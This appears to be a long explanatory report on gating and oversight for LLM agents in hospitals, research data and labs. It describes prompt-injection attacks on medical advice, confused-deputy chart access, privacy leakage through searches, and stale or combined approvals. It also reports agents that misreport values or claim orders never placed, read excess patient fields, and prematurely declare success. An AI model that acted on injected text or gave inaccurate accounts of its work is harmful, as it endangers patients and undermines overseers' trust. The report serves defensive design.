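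Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, took correct runs from MedAgentBench, a simulated health record, and deleted the step where the agent looked up a required blood test before placing its order. The benchmark's own grader accepted all 38 altered runs because the final orders were still right. A gate that checks only the order would make the same mistake, and the next agent that skips the lookup might place a wrong order.

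The gate also has to track earlier orders. If the hospital caps each order at 40 mEq, an agent could place three 40 mEq orders in an hour without breaking the rule. A cap on the daily total prevents this, but the gate must then count what nurses and doctors have already given, as well as the agent's own orders.

If the order passes, the gate checks whether it needs approval. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* recommends explicit approval for every clinical order and every change to the medication list, while an agent that only routes messages could get permission for a whole session. If the hospital has delegated small oral doses of potassium, the gate lets this order through. Otherwise, it holds the order for a doctor.

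### An approval for one order

When the doctor clicks "approve", the gate has to tie that approval to the order on the screen. It can do this with a digest, a short code computed from the full text of the order. If the agent later submits a different dose, such as 80 mEq, or the approved dose for a different patient, the digest won't match and the gate will reject the order.

Santos-Grueiro collected 17 advisories about flaws that the makers of three agent products had since fixed. In 12 of them, the product did something the approval didn't cover, even though nothing had changed between the approval and the action. In Cursor, a coding tool, users could approve a command without seeing some of its arguments. The medical equivalent would be an approval screen that shows the drug and the dose but omits that the order repeats every four hours. These counts can't be used to estimate how often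 such failures happen, because Santos-Grueiro went looking for this kind of flaw.

An approval should also work only once. If the network fails after the gate sends an order but before the confirmation comes back, the agent may treat the order as lost and submit it again, and the patient could get a double dose. To prevent this, the approval can contain a one-time number that the EHR records when it accepts the order. The EHR then rejects any later order with the same number.

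### Stale approvals

Now suppose the doctor approves the order at 9:00, when the latest potassium result is 3.3. At 9:10 the laboratory reports a new result of 5.6, which is too high. At 9:12 the agent submits the order. The fingerprint matches and the doctor hasn't withdrawn the approval, but the reason for the order no longer applies. In five of Santos-Grueiro's 17 advisories, an approval still took effect after a broadly similar change, such as somebody rewriting a script after a user had approved it.

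The remedy, which Santos-Grueiro calls commit-time authorization, is to store each approval with the facts behind it and compare those facts with the record when the order takes effect. The gate must make the comparison and write the order in one indivisible step. Otherwise, a new potassium result could arrive between the two.

Stopping a forbidden action is harder when approvals are in one system and orders are in another, because neither system can block changes in the other. Santos-Grueiro proposes that the approval system issue a reservation that covers one exact order, works once and soon expires. The electronic health record uses up the reservation as it writes the order. But a doctor who changes her mind can't cancel a reservation that has already been issued. A shorter lifetime reduces the time this problem can last, but more reservations will expire before anyone uses them.

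A gate can also wrongly allow an order by combining two approvals, neither of which is sufficient alone. Suppose Dr. Lee approves the potassium order, and then a new blood test arrives. Dr. Shah approves the order again in light of the new result but later withdraws that approval. If the gate checks separately whether any approval is still active and whether any approval refers to the current blood test, Dr. Lee's passes the first check and Dr. Shah's passes the second, even though no active approval covers the order given the new result. To prevent this, the gate has to find a single approval that passes every check. Santos-Grueiro proved with the proof-checking language Lean that a gate built this way can't combine two approvals, provided that every order goes through the gate and the systems that issue approvals label them correctly.

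Someone still has to choose which changes to the patient's chart cancel an approval. If every change did, recording the patient's lunch would block an approved potassium order, but if only a new potassium result did, the order would still go through after a sudden fall in kidney function.

A patient's condition can also change while the record stays the same. *Approved Too Late* (2026) examines systems that keep changing after a model approves an action, so that an approval that was right when given can become wrong. Potassium can rise for hours before anyone draws blood, and a gate that compares records won't detect the change. So the hospital should also set a maximum age for approvals, which might be an hour on an intensive care unit and a day in a clinic.

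### Roles and workflows in Mozi

Mozi, a drug-discovery system released in March 2026, uses a supervisor agent to divide a project among workers (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026). In the mode meant for production, software removes tools from each worker's list according to its role. For example, the worker that searches the literature can't start expensive simulations of how molecules bind to a protein. A debugging mode gives every worker all the tools, so a laboratory that left it on would lose this protection.

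Longer projects follow a fixed workflow, from choosing a target protein to refining candidate drugs. Software checks the data between steps and repairs some problems, such as missing parts of a protein structure. The workflow pauses at certain points, and a scientist can approve the results, correct a parameter or return to an earlier step.

Cao and colleagues tested Mozi on 88 drug-discovery tasks. With the larger of two Qwen3 models, Mozi got 33 of 54 classification questions right, compared with 20 for Biomni using the same model. With the smaller model, Mozi got 25 right and Biomni got 23. They also ran three complete projects, on Crohn's disease, Parkinson's disease and sepsis. In the Parkinson's project, a scientist used one of the pauses to replace the software's choice of binding site. Everything took place on computers, and nobody made or tested the resulting molecules.

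These results are evidence that Mozi can do useful work within its limits, but they don't measure whether the limits hold, because none of the tests counted the forbidden calls the filter stopped. The filter also can't detect when the supervisor, itself a model, assigns a job to the wrong worker. If the supervisor wrongly assigns a compute-intensive simulation to the computation worker, that worker has permission to run it.

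Cao and colleagues promise in their abstract to "completely mitigate error accumulation", which is too strong, because they found that agents often repeated failed calls and, with open-source models, invented parameters that didn't exist. Parameter validation would reject such calls, but the project would still be stuck.

### Compiling clinical rules

*From Guardrails to Compilers* (Zheng, Chua and colleagues, VLDB 2026 workshop on biomedical data) proposes a more ambitious approach, in which software translates a doctor's request into a complete plan of tool calls, with safety checks built in, before anything runs. A compiler similarly turns a program into instructions and rejects the program if it breaks the language's rules.

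The main example is a patient with advanced colorectal cancer whose tumor has a KRAS mutation. An agent might suggest cetuximab, which guidelines rule out for tumors with this mutation. Many current systems would have to catch the error in the agent's finished text. The proposed system forbids recommending this class of drug for a tumor with this mutation, so the software changes the plan to log a warning instead.

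Zheng and colleagues sort the rules that clinicians already follow into six classes:

- what guidelines forbid or require
- correct use of medical codes
- a traceable source for each claim
- limits that depend on the patient's history, such as kidney function
- rules about sharing data between institutions
- uncertainty and clinical judgment

The last class exists because doctors sometimes have good reasons to depart from a guideline, for example when a patient has run out of standard treatments. The software would block any action that breaks a hard rule, but would let a doctor override a softer rule if she signs the override and gives a reason.

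Checking an agent's whole plan could catch problems that a gate checking one call at a time would miss. An agent might have permission to query two hospitals' databases but not to combine the results. Each query would pass on its own, but the plan would fail the check because it combines the results. But agents often revise their plans as results arrive, so the software would have to repeat the check after every revision.

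Zheng and colleagues propose this system but say they haven't built it. They expect most checks to be database lookups that take little computation, but they haven't measured this. Turning guidelines into code is probably the hardest part, because guidelines have many exceptions and change several times a year. The researchers plan to encode only the clearest rules and test them on past patients, counting both the good orders the rules would have blocked and the bad ones they would have allowed. As a first step, they suggest building one class of rules for one real clinical workload, which seems much more achievable than the full design.

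### Fixed rules and permission checkers

A fixed rule gives the same answer every time, and a hospital can test it before using it, but it covers only the mistakes somebody anticipated. A permission checker, which is a second model that judges whether an action is authorized, can recognize mistakes that nobody listed. It can also miss obvious ones, and anyone who can write text that it reads may be able to mislead it.

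Ghafouri's study compares the two approaches on health-record tasks, including potassium orders. From 193 correct runs, she made 416 copies, each with one added error. A fixed-rule program and six open-weight models then judged the copies. The table shows the share of errors that the rules caught and the share that a majority of the models caught.

| Error | Fixed rules | Majority of six models |
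|---|---|---|
| Wrong patient | 100% | 100% |
| Dose ten times too high or too low | 100% | 100% |
| Wrong unit | 30% | 100% |
| Order contradicts the blood test | 100% | 85% |
| Required blood test skipped | 100% | 95% |
| Agent misreports a value | 70% | 35% |
| Agent reports an order it never placed | 100% | 90% |
| Wrong code for a drug, test or referral | 0% | 100% |
| All errors | 71% | 87% |

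Together, the two methods caught 97% of the errors, because they tended to miss different ones. The rules caught every error of five kinds but none of the wrong codes, all of which the models caught. But MedGemma, the only medically trained model, missed four of the nine tenfold overdoses, which a simple dose limit would have stopped.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models. Ghafouri started only from runs that the fixed rules had already passed, so the study couldn't show how often those rules would flag a correct order. The models are also fairly small, and better ones might catch more. But the test was too easy in one way, because the models read each run after it had finished, while a gate has to decide before the order goes out.

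A model that checks an agent's actions needs access to the patient's record. When the checking models received the agent's tool calls but not the responses from the electronic health record, they flagged about 40% of correct runs. With the responses, they flagged 7%. Adding the agent's reasoning didn't help overall, and it made the models worse at detecting misreported values. A hospital should probably give its checker the record but not the agent's reasoning.

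A sensible design would also let the checker stop an order or send it to a doctor, but never overrule a fixed rule. Then a mistaken checker might fail to stop a bad order, but it couldn't release one that the rules had blocked.

### What gating costs

Fixed checks take very little time. In Santos-Grueiro's tests, a process that took about 50 milliseconds ran less than a millisecond longer on average with the gate than with a simpler authorization check. The gate also refused no valid changes in the runs where nobody had withdrawn approval. Checks by a model take longer. Pylarinou and colleagues put an extra round of self-review at 0.8 to 1.5 seconds, still far less than the time an order may spend waiting for a busy doctor.

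A correct refusal can still leave necessary work undone. In 42 of Santos-Grueiro's runs for each model, the agent could have fixed the problem after losing its authority, for instance by preparing the change again from the current record. GPT-5.6 Sol fixed it in 30 of those runs and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 16. If the gate refuses a potassium order because the blood test is too old, the agent should request a new test. The patient still has low potassium, so the gate should also alert a nurse in case the agent doesn't request the test.

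False alarms matter more with permission checkers. Of Ghafouri's six models, gpt-oss 120B caught the most errors, 96%, but flagged 14% of correct runs. Gemma 3 27B caught 85% and flagged only 3%. In the invented refill clinic, 3% of refills are wrong, a wrong one costs $5,000, and blocking a correct one costs $1,000. If every flag blocked a refill, gpt-oss would prevent an average of $144 in losses per refill and cause $136, a net gain of only $8. Gemma would prevent about $128 and cause $29, a net gain of roughly $98.

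The clinic could avoid most of this cost by sending flagged refills to a doctor instead of blocking them. At $10 per review, handling all of gpt-oss's flags would cost about $1.65 per refill. This works only if the doctor takes the flags seriously. Ghafouri calculates that if 1% of runs contained an error, only a quarter of the best model's warnings would be correct.

Fixed rules are already a problem in hospitals, where clinicians override about 90% of drug-interaction alerts that aren't tailored to the patient, according to Zheng and colleagues. They also describe a 2024 trial in intensive care units in which tailored alerts reduced the use of high-risk drug combinations.

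## What limits does an agent need when it only reads?

An agent that can't place orders or run instruments may still need a permission gate, because to read it has to send requests out and take text in, and both can do harm. Suppose a clinic uses an agent to help answer patients' messages. A woman with acute porphyria, a rare disease in which certain drugs can set off dangerous attacks, writes that an urgent-care center has prescribed her an antibiotic. She asks whether the drug is safe and pastes in a paragraph she found online. The agent opens her chart, searches the literature and drafts a reply for a nurse to check and send.

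The agent changes nothing in the patient's record, but its searches could still reveal her illness to outsiders, and the pasted paragraph could influence what it does. If it relies on a retracted paper, it could also lead the nurse to tell her that a dangerous drug is safe.

### What leaves with a search

A search for the antibiotic together with "acute porphyria" reveals very little about the patient. If the agent adds that she is 31, pregnant and living in Duluth, whoever runs the search engine could probably work out who she is. The agent might also spread these details over several searches that are harmless alone but could identify her when combined, which is called the mosaic effect. If the model runs on another company's computers, that company also receives everything the agent reads.

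In *MosaicLeaks*, Gurung, Gella and colleagues (2026) measured how much an agent's web searches reveal about private documents. They wrote 1,001 research tasks, most of which required an agent to alternate between a company's private documents and the web. A second model saw only the web searches and tried to infer what the documents contained. The table shows the results for one small model, Qwen3-4B.

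| Version of the agent | Tasks fully solved | Tasks that leaked private facts |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 48.7% | 34.0% |
| Trained only to solve tasks | 59.3% | 51.8% |
| Trained to solve tasks and protect privacy | 58.1% | 6.5% |
| The same, with all names removed from searches | 52.6% | 1.1% |

Telling the original model not to leak reduced leakage only to 25.5%, mostly because the model searched less. Privacy training reduced leakage much more and barely lowered accuracy. The trained agent searched the web more than the original did, but named the company in far fewer of its searches. The leakage figures depend on the eavesdropper. When Claude Opus 4.7 played that role on 100 of the tasks, it found that the privacy-trained agent leaked in 14.3% of them, about twice the rate that the usual eavesdropper found. The tasks used synthetic company documents, so the rates for patient records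 could be quite different.

Another approach is to give the private details to a small local model and send an outside model only a disguised version. On medical exam questions, *PAAC* (2026) reports 88.2% accuracy and 16.6% leakage for a system of this kind, while Gemini 3 Flash alone had 71.3% accuracy and 53.9% leakage. Disguising text is error-prone. In a published example from a logic puzzle, the software labeled the word "different" as a person's age.

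An agent may also read more than it needs. *PrivacyPeek* (2026) describes a test in which an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4 had to report two of a patient's blood results. It could have requested only those two fields but requested the whole record, which included the patient's national identity number and home address. Its answer contained only the blood results, but it revealed the identity number in response to a follow-up question. *Accessed, never disclosed* (2026) points out that checking final answers would miss this excess access. Least privilege should therefore apply to fields as well as tools, with the gate returning only the fields the task requires.

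### The confused deputy

The pasted paragraph raises an older problem in computer security, known as the confused deputy. A confused deputy is a program that someone else has led to use its legitimate access on their behalf. In the standard example, a compiler on a shared computer has permission to write to the billing file because it records charges there. A user without that permission asks the compiler to save some output under the billing file's name, and the compiler overwrites the billing records.

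LLM agents are especially prone to this because the model receives its instructions and the material it is reading as one stream of text. Text that exploits this is called a prompt injection. Goh and colleagues note that it could sit in an imported clinical note or an outside document, so the patient who pastes it in may be innocent. If the clinic's agent can open every chart, a stranger who wrote the injected text might get it to open another patient's. A gate that checks only whether the agent may read charts would allow this. The gate should also check whose message the agent is answering, and let the agent open only that person's chart.

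Models have often failed this kind of test. In *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025) simulated 216 conversations with patients, and the injected text succeeded in 94.4% of trials. Some of the resulting advice recommended that pregnant patients take drugs such as thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects. Newer models resist injection better. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) cites OpenAI's report that GPT-5.6 Sol fails one-sixth as often as a model from four months earlier. Even so, a clinic that reads thousands of messages a week needs a defense that still works when the model fails.

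Using a team of models instead of one doesn't reliably protect against misleading text. In *The Model Knows Better*, Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026) added one misleading passage to each of 591 medical exam questions and gave them to single models and to teams of models that discuss a case. They counted how often a correct answer changed to the wrong one the passage argued for. With Qwen, this happened in 28.7% of cases for the single model and 26.8% for one of the teams. With Llama, the team did worse than the single model, at 60.9% against 52.2%. Every member of the team reads the same passage, so they tend to make the same mistake and then agree with each other.

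### Separating reading from acting

In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) assume that the model can be fooled. Their rule is that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger a consequential action.

One design pairs a model that can call tools but never receives untrusted text with a second model that reads the untrusted text but has no tools. An instruction hidden in the text therefore never reaches the model that could carry it out. When the second model finds, say, an email address, ordinary software stores it under a label such as `$VAR`. The first model can then request a message to `$VAR` without receiving the address itself, which the software fills in just before sending.

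The stored value and the second model's reply can still be false. With separation, the porphyria patient's pasted paragraph couldn't make the agent open another chart, but it could still lead the model to describe the antibiotic as safe. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues argue for their designs case by case and don't measure how well they work.

Sakib and colleagues tested a defense against injected false text that separates a patient's findings, such as test results, from judgments, such as diagnoses and recommendations. If a judgment may have influenced the answer, a model checks each judgment against the findings alone, and the system answers again without the judgments that fail. This cut the success rate of injected text to 4% to 7% and cost about $2 per 1,000 records. The rate was 10% to 24% with the best existing defense, which looks for commands and so misses false text that reads like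 an ordinary clinical note.

The defense worked less well in other tests. In a test with written recommendations instead of multiple-choice answers, harmful answers from one team fell only from 26.5% to 14.1%. An attacker who could see each answer and try again still succeeded in 27% to 35% of cases. The defense also assumes the findings are true, so it can't detect a false lab value.

The defense also discards good advice. On the hardest questions, a true and helpful note raised accuracy from 37% to 83% without the defense but only to 52% with it, because the checking model rejected notes that it lacked the information to confirm. It might reject a specialist's comment about a rare disease like porphyria for the same reason.

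Whether the defense is worthwhile depends partly on how common injected text is. The defense made 0.2% of correct answers wrong when there was no injected text, and it saved about 23% of them for the Qwen team when there was. If all wrong answers were equally bad, it would do more good than harm once injected text appeared in about 1% of records. Most clinics probably see much less than that, but an attacker can choose the most harmful wrong answer, which is a good reason to use the defense anyway.

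### Tracking data and closing the exits

Software can also label data by its source and check the labels whenever the agent tries to send something. Shim and colleagues built such a system for personal assistants, which checks every attempt to write or share, whether or not the model flags a privacy risk. A separate model, which never sees the conversation, compares the outgoing text with the protected records. Leakage was between 0% and 3.3%. The system scored 72.4% for usefulness on ordinary tasks, slightly below the 75.9% scored by the best of the other defenses.

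They also showed that old tests can be misleading. A defense written entirely into the prompt had leaked 1.9% to 3.0% of private items under the attacks its designers knew about, but it leaked 43.8% to 75.6% under three new ones. Their own system isn't designed to stop prompt injection, so a clinic would need separation as well.

*An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data* (2026) compares fixed controls on outgoing data with controls that rely on a model's judgment. The fixed controls stopped all seven kinds of attack on all 20 tasks. Two model-based defenses each let five kinds succeed on at least some tasks.

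The strictest defense is to block the agent's outbound access while it has sensitive data open. The clinic's agent could search a copy of PubMed on the clinic's own computers, so no search would leave the clinic. It would lose access to the rest of the web and wouldn't see new papers or retractions until someone updated the copy.

### Retracted and invented findings

Journals retract papers they can no longer stand behind, often because of serious errors or misconduct. Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, tested nine free AI tools on 15 retracted papers. They asked each tool for an overview of the topic, relevant articles and a summary of the paper, and then whether and why the journal had retracted it. ChatGPT 5 did best, answering all five questions correctly for 8 of the papers. Three tools made for research, SciSpace,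 ScienceOS and Consensus, didn't do this for any paper. In its overviews, SciSpace presented 8 of the 15 papers without a warning.

The tests took place in mid-2025, and current tools may well do better. The scoring was also strict, with no credit for a tool that called a retracted paper "controversial". Labenbacher and colleagues suggest that the research tools did badly because some rely on their own databases, which are not regularly synchronized with PubMed.

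An agent that rarely relies on retracted papers may be failing to find them. *AI misuse of retracted literature* reports that, on 93 questions each drawn from a retracted stem-cell paper, ChatGPT relied on retracted work in 74 answers, Grok 3 in 53 and DeepSeek in one. But ChatGPT was also the best at finding the particular paper behind a question, so DeepSeek may have missed the papers rather than recognized that they were retracted.

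A clinic should use ordinary software, not a model, to check whether papers are retracted. The software can look up each citation in PubMed and the Retraction Watch database, and drop any that are retracted or don't exist. It won't catch real papers cited for claims they don't contain, or false claims that a model absorbed in training and repeats without a source. Goh and colleagues cite an experiment in which medical misinformation in 0.001% of the training text made a model more likely to produce harmful medical text.

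The check must also be repeated before anyone acts on the finding. A research agent might pick a target gene in March from a paper that the journal retracts in June, and another agent might order materials for the experiment in July. The first agent must store the source with the claim so that software can check the paper again before the order goes out.

### Controlled-access research data

Some data come with rules that forbid an agent from reading them in the usual way. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) keeps many people's genetic data under controlled access. Researchers request access for a particular project, name everyone who will use the data and agree not to pass the data on.

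NIH's *Protecting Human Genomic Data when Developing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools and Applications* (2025) applies that agreement to AI. Entering controlled-access data into a public AI tool violates the agreement. An agent's model receives whatever its tools return, so an agent that runs on a public chatbot service can't open these files without violating it. A private contract with the model's provider might not solve the problem, because the agreement also forbids giving the data to anyone outside the approved application without NIH's written approval.

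A laboratory could run the model inside its approved computing environment. It could also have an outside model write the analysis code from a description of the files, then run that code itself where the data are stored. In that case, the laboratory would have to check what it sends back to the model, because even an error message can contain a line of somebody's data.

NIH also treats a model trained on controlled-access data as a derivative of the data. Approved researchers may build one if NIH has approved that use, but they may share it only with approved collaborators and must delete it when the project closes. These rules are stricter than those for most software because they protect patient privacy. *Protecting patient privacy in clinical foundation models* (2026) warns that a model can reveal sensitive information from its training records, and that patients may be identifiable even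 after their names have been removed.

These are interim rules. In December 2025, NIH (2025) proposed a broader policy on controlled-access data and accepted comments until March 18, 2026. The American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA, 2026) urged NIH to explicitly support AI development inside controlled-access environments. NIH doesn't appear to have issued a final policy by early December 2026, so the 2025 restrictions apparently still apply.

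### Answering the patient's message

To handle the porphyria patient's message, the clinic could have ordinary software identify her from her login and fetch only her diagnoses, medications, allergies, pregnancy status and recent kidney tests. The agent would have no way to open another chart.

A model without tools reads her message and the pasted paragraph, then fills in a short form. The form has fields for the drug (which must be chosen from the clinic's list) and the type of question, and a box for urgent symptoms. Only the form passes to the next step. If the paragraph misleads the model, the model can enter a wrong answer but can't add an instruction.

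Software then builds a search from the drug and the diagnosis, runs it on the local copy of PubMed and removes retracted papers. A second model without tools or internet access receives the form, the chart data and the remaining abstracts, and drafts a reply. The abstracts were also written by strangers, so the draft may still be wrong. The software shows the nurse the draft beside the abstracts it cites, and removes all other links because opening a link can send data out.

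This design is less flexible than one agent that does everything. The patient might mention that her urine has turned dark, which can be a sign of a porphyria attack. If the model reading her message doesn't tick the box for urgent symptoms, the drafting model won't get that information, so the nurse has to read the original message as well as the draft.

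## How is an agent kept within limits when it runs laboratory instruments?

An agent that runs instruments moves liquids, heats mixtures and uses up samples. A single project can take hundreds of small actions, too many for a person to approve one at a time. The software's record of what is on the bench may also be wrong, and a permission gate that relies on it will then let the wrong actions through.

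To handle the number of actions, researchers at the University of Toronto had a person approve a whole series of measurements at once. In *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues, 2026), their agent looked for the best way to make a dye from the chemical p-toluidine. The reaction needs an oxidant, and the agent proposed testing six oxidant systems at four amounts each, plus four controls, for a total of 28 reactions. Chemists reviewed the design, and people mixed the reactions by hand in the wells of a plastic plate.

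The plate then went into a liquid chromatography-mass spectrometry (LC-MS) instrument, which separates the components of a sample and measures their masses. The agent chose a well, ordered an injection (one run of one sample), interpreted the result and decided what to measure next.

### One approval for a whole campaign

Before the campaign, the agent drafted a set of limits from the researcher's instructions, and the researcher approved them. The limits specified the objective, the way to score each well, the measurement method, the wells the agent could use, the volume of each injection and the maximum number of injections. The agent could then order any measurement within those limits without asking again. This is delegated authority, roughly level A3 on Liu and Liu's clinical scale.

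The researcher also had to turn on a switch called the execution toggle. The approval sets the limits on what the agent may do, and the researcher can use the toggle to stop the agent before its next state-changing action without rewriting those limits. An emergency stop overrides both the approval and the toggle.

This saved the researcher a lot of waiting. At one point the researcher sent no messages for 8 hours and 27 minutes, while the agent submitted 13 wells and analyzed 16 results. If each well had needed approval, somebody would have had to be available 13 times.

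### From proposal to instrument

The agent couldn't send commands to the instrument itself. Each request for an injection had to pass a series of checks:

1. On the laboratory's server, software checked the request's parameters, the emergency stop, the toggle, the campaign limits and the method.
2. The database service checked that the sample existed and that the researcher's project covered it, and then created a record of the planned measurement.
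3. A program on the instrument's own computer reserved the instrument and checked its condition, the length of the queue and a separate list of approved methods.
4. After submission, software checked whether the run had actually started.

The agent made 465 tool calls in the main campaign room. The checks refused or deferred 12 requests, all within the first 52 minutes.

| Reason | Requests | What the check prevented |
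|---|---|---|
| The execution toggle was off | 1 | An injection before the researcher had enabled them |
| The campaign already existed | 2 | A second set of limits for the same experiment |
| Another session was using the instrument | 2 | Two sessions competing for it |
| The agent repeated an identical call | 3 | An endless loop of requests |
| The well was already in the queue | 3 | Spending the budget twice on one well |
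| The queue was full | 1 | More than 20 waiting runs |

Each refusal included an explanation, and the agent adjusted. For example, when the toggle was off, the agent posted its request for the researcher to review.

That was the only refusal that clearly stopped the agent from doing something without permission. Most of the others kept it from duplicating work or interfering with other runs. The checks on the method, wells, volume and budget refused nothing, because the agent stayed within those limits, so there is only weak evidence that these checks work. A laboratory could test them by deliberately sending requests that break each limit.

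### The budget change

The researcher approved the campaign with a budget of 20 injections. About 20 minutes later, the researcher asked the agent to measure every well and raised the budget to 30. The interface had no way to amend an approved campaign, so the change went directly into the campaign's record, outside the approval step. The software then enforced the new limit.

The change turned out to make no difference. The campaign used 20 injections, 16 on wells the agent hadn't measured yet and 4 on repeats, so it would have stayed within the original budget. Another 12 injections took place outside the campaign, 11 of them before its approval, and didn't count toward the budget. A laboratory that wants to cap an agent's total use of an instrument would have to count those too.

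The researcher was entitled to raise the limit, but any other person or program able to write to that record could have raised it too. As with an approved potassium order, the software could store a digest of the approved limits and refuse to run the campaign if the limits no longer matched it. Researchers often change their minds during an experiment, and they will keep bypassing the interface unless it also has a quick way to approve an amendment.

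Nobody used the emergency stop during the campaign, so it remains untested. It is supposed to refuse new requests and keep the agent from resuming until a person releases the stop. It doesn't interrupt an injection that has already started, which is fine for a chromatography run of a few minutes but wouldn't be for an overheating reaction. The team also hasn't tested a campaign that pauses when something goes wrong and waits for a person's decision.

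### What one plate can show

The campaign produced usable data from 26 of the 28 wells. Potassium permanganate was by far the best oxidant. The well with the most permanganate gave the most dye, and no other oxidant reached 10% of that well's output. The researchers reanalyzed the signals with the instrument maker's software and got the same winner. Three organic chemists reviewed the agent's identification of the dye and found it consistent with the data.

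These checks support the agent's reading of the data, but they can't show that the plate was prepared correctly. As the amount of permanganate doubled from well to well, the dye signal was 30%, 78%, 27% and then 100% of the best well's. There may be a chemical explanation, or somebody may have made a mistake preparing one of the wells. Each condition had only one well, so you can't tell which.

The campaign also couldn't show whether the agent chooses wells sensibly, because the researcher had asked for every well. The team tested this by replaying the data through a simulated instrument, which returned the stored result for whichever well the agent picked. The agent ran on Claude Opus 5, with a limit of between 1 and 28 injections per replay. It never found the best well with a limit of 1 or 2, but did so in two of three replays with a limit of 4 and in every replay with 8 or more. It typically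 reached the best well at about the seventh injection, compared with an average of 14.5 for a random order.

A random order is easy to beat, though, because the agent knew what was in each well. Measuring the largest amount of each of the six oxidants first would have found the best well within six injections. That plan would have needed some luck, since the best well might have contained a smaller amount. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a fair test would compare the agent with fixed schedules and standard optimization methods.

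The budget also seemed to affect how the agent searched. When it had 28 injections, enough for every well, it went through the plate in order and didn't reach the best well until the 21st injection. This was a single replay, but it suggests that people setting a limit should also consider what behavior the limit encourages.

All 23 replays used the same plate, so they are not 23 independent experiments. The study used one plate, one model and one instrument, which is enough to show that campaign-level approval is workable, but not how often the checks would fail or how another model would behave. The stakes were also low, because the agent only measured reactions that people had already made, and a bad choice mostly wasted instrument time. An agent that chose which reactions to run would also need hazard checks, which this system didn't have.

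### A token for each operation

Campaign limits work when somebody can list the permitted measurements in advance, which is much harder if the agent writes its own control programs. Wang, Qi and colleagues at Duke University built a gate for such an agent, described in *A hardware-safety-gated system for LLM-written native ARTIQ control code* (2026). Their experiment traps electrically charged atoms and molecules and controls them with lasers.

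Every tool call in this system needs a token that is valid only for that exact call. When the agent submits a script, software first screens it for forbidden commands. It then runs the script in a simulator on a separate computer, lists every operation the script would perform, and compares each frequency, voltage and pulse with the device's limits. If all are within the limits, the software issues a single-use token; if any exceeds its limit, it blocks the script. If the script uses a device with no listed limits, or the simulation is inconclusive, the software sends the script to a person.

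A person must also authorize any operation that could cause irreversible damage and any use of instruments that the simulator doesn't cover. A person can issue tokens that allow repeated use, so this system also involves some delegation.

Some equipment is off limits to the agent. The software rejects any script that operates the valve for letting oxygen into the vacuum chamber. The agent has no connection to the oven that supplies the atoms, which is the stronger protection because it doesn't depend on anyone configuring the software check correctly.

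In a test, the gate approved all 631 realistic calibration scripts, so people would have little reason to bypass it. Deliberate attempts to evade it exposed gaps, so it protects better against honest mistakes than against a determined attacker.

The simulator follows only one path through each script because it returns a count of zero whenever the script reads the light detector. If a script raises a laser's power only after a count above ten, the simulation never reaches that step. The software rejects scripts that branch in this way when it can recognize them, which makes the system safer but limits the experiments the agent can write.

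As in a hospital, an approval can become outdated. To save time, the software records which scripts have passed simulation and doesn't simulate them again. If an operator later tightens a limit, a script approved under the old limit can still run until the operator clears its stored approval by hand.

A script can also respect every limit and still be scientifically useless. The agent, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, built a working set of calibration routines with little help. But when asked to cancel magnetic noise from power lines, it repeatedly declared success too early, and an operator had to redirect it. Wang and colleagues deliberately did not design the gate to check whether an experiment makes sense.

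### Limits that software can check

*Safe-SDL* (2026) proposes a more general way to write limits for a self-driving laboratory (SDL), in which software chooses experiments and automated instruments carry them out in a loop. It represents the laboratory's state as a list of numbers, x, such as temperatures, pressures and robot arm positions. Each limit is a condition of the form c(x) ≤ 0. For a reactor that must not exceed 80°C, c(x) would be T − 80, where T is the reactor's temperature in °C.

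If the heater stayed on until the reactor reached 80°C, the temperature would probably overshoot. *Safe-SDL* therefore adds a control barrier function, which restricts how fast the laboratory can approach a limit. Let h = 80 − T be the remaining margin. In its simplest form, the rule is

**dh/dt ≥ −γh,**

where γ is a constant that the laboratory chooses. For the reactor, this means that the temperature can't rise faster than γ × (80 − T). If γ is 0.1 per minute, the reactor can heat up by 5°C a minute when it is at 30°C, by 1°C a minute at 70°C, and not at all at 80°C. If the agent requests 3°C a minute at 70°C, the controller reduces this to 1°C, the closest permitted value.

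This works only if the controller can slow the heating. Some reactions produce so much heat that turning off the heater won't stop them, so the software has to catch the problem before the reaction starts. In an example from the paper, an agent proposes adding all of the catalyst at once. A simulation predicts a temperature spike to 300°C, and the software rejects the command. The agent then proposes adding the catalyst drop by drop over 30 minutes, which the software accepts.

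Every operation in *Safe-SDL* goes through a similar sequence. The software logs the request, locks the equipment, records its current state and simulates the whole change. If the simulation stays within the limits, the software runs the operation and uses sensors to confirm the result. The lock prevents another agent from using the same reactor between the simulation and the run.

*Safe-SDL* supports its design mainly with evidence from other groups' systems and from benchmarks in which models failed to recognize laboratory hazards, so it isn't clear how well the complete design would work. The paper also suggests letting a system act within strict limits, without continuous monitoring, once it has completed enough operations without an incident, typically hundreds. Even 300 operations without an incident would be compatible with an incident rate of about 1%, which is far too high for work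 that could cause an explosion.

### Automated biology

OpenAI's work with Ginkgo Bioworks is probably the best-documented case of an LLM agent directing automated biology, and its main safeguard was to give the model very little control over the instruments. According to *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Ginkgo's staff wrote all the programs that ran the robots. GPT-5 could only fill in a plate description listing the reagents and their amounts for each well.

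Software then checked the plate's layout, controls, and number of copies of each recipe, and whether the reagents and volumes were allowed. The team generated twice as many designs as it needed because some failed these checks. Of the 480 plates that GPT-5 designed and the laboratory ran, two had fundamental flaws.

In one of these plates, GPT-5 had changed the required amount of a buffer to make room for other reagents, and the total volume went over the limit. The staff then added a rule to prevent this. In the other, GPT-5 incorrectly converted nanoliters to microliters, so every well contained only two sugars, glucose and ribose, and the plate produced no protein.

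Two flawed plates in 480 is about 0.4%, but that rate excludes the bad designs the software had already removed and any flaws that nobody found. The consequences were mild, though the same mistake in converting units would be much more serious in a system that prepared doses for patients.

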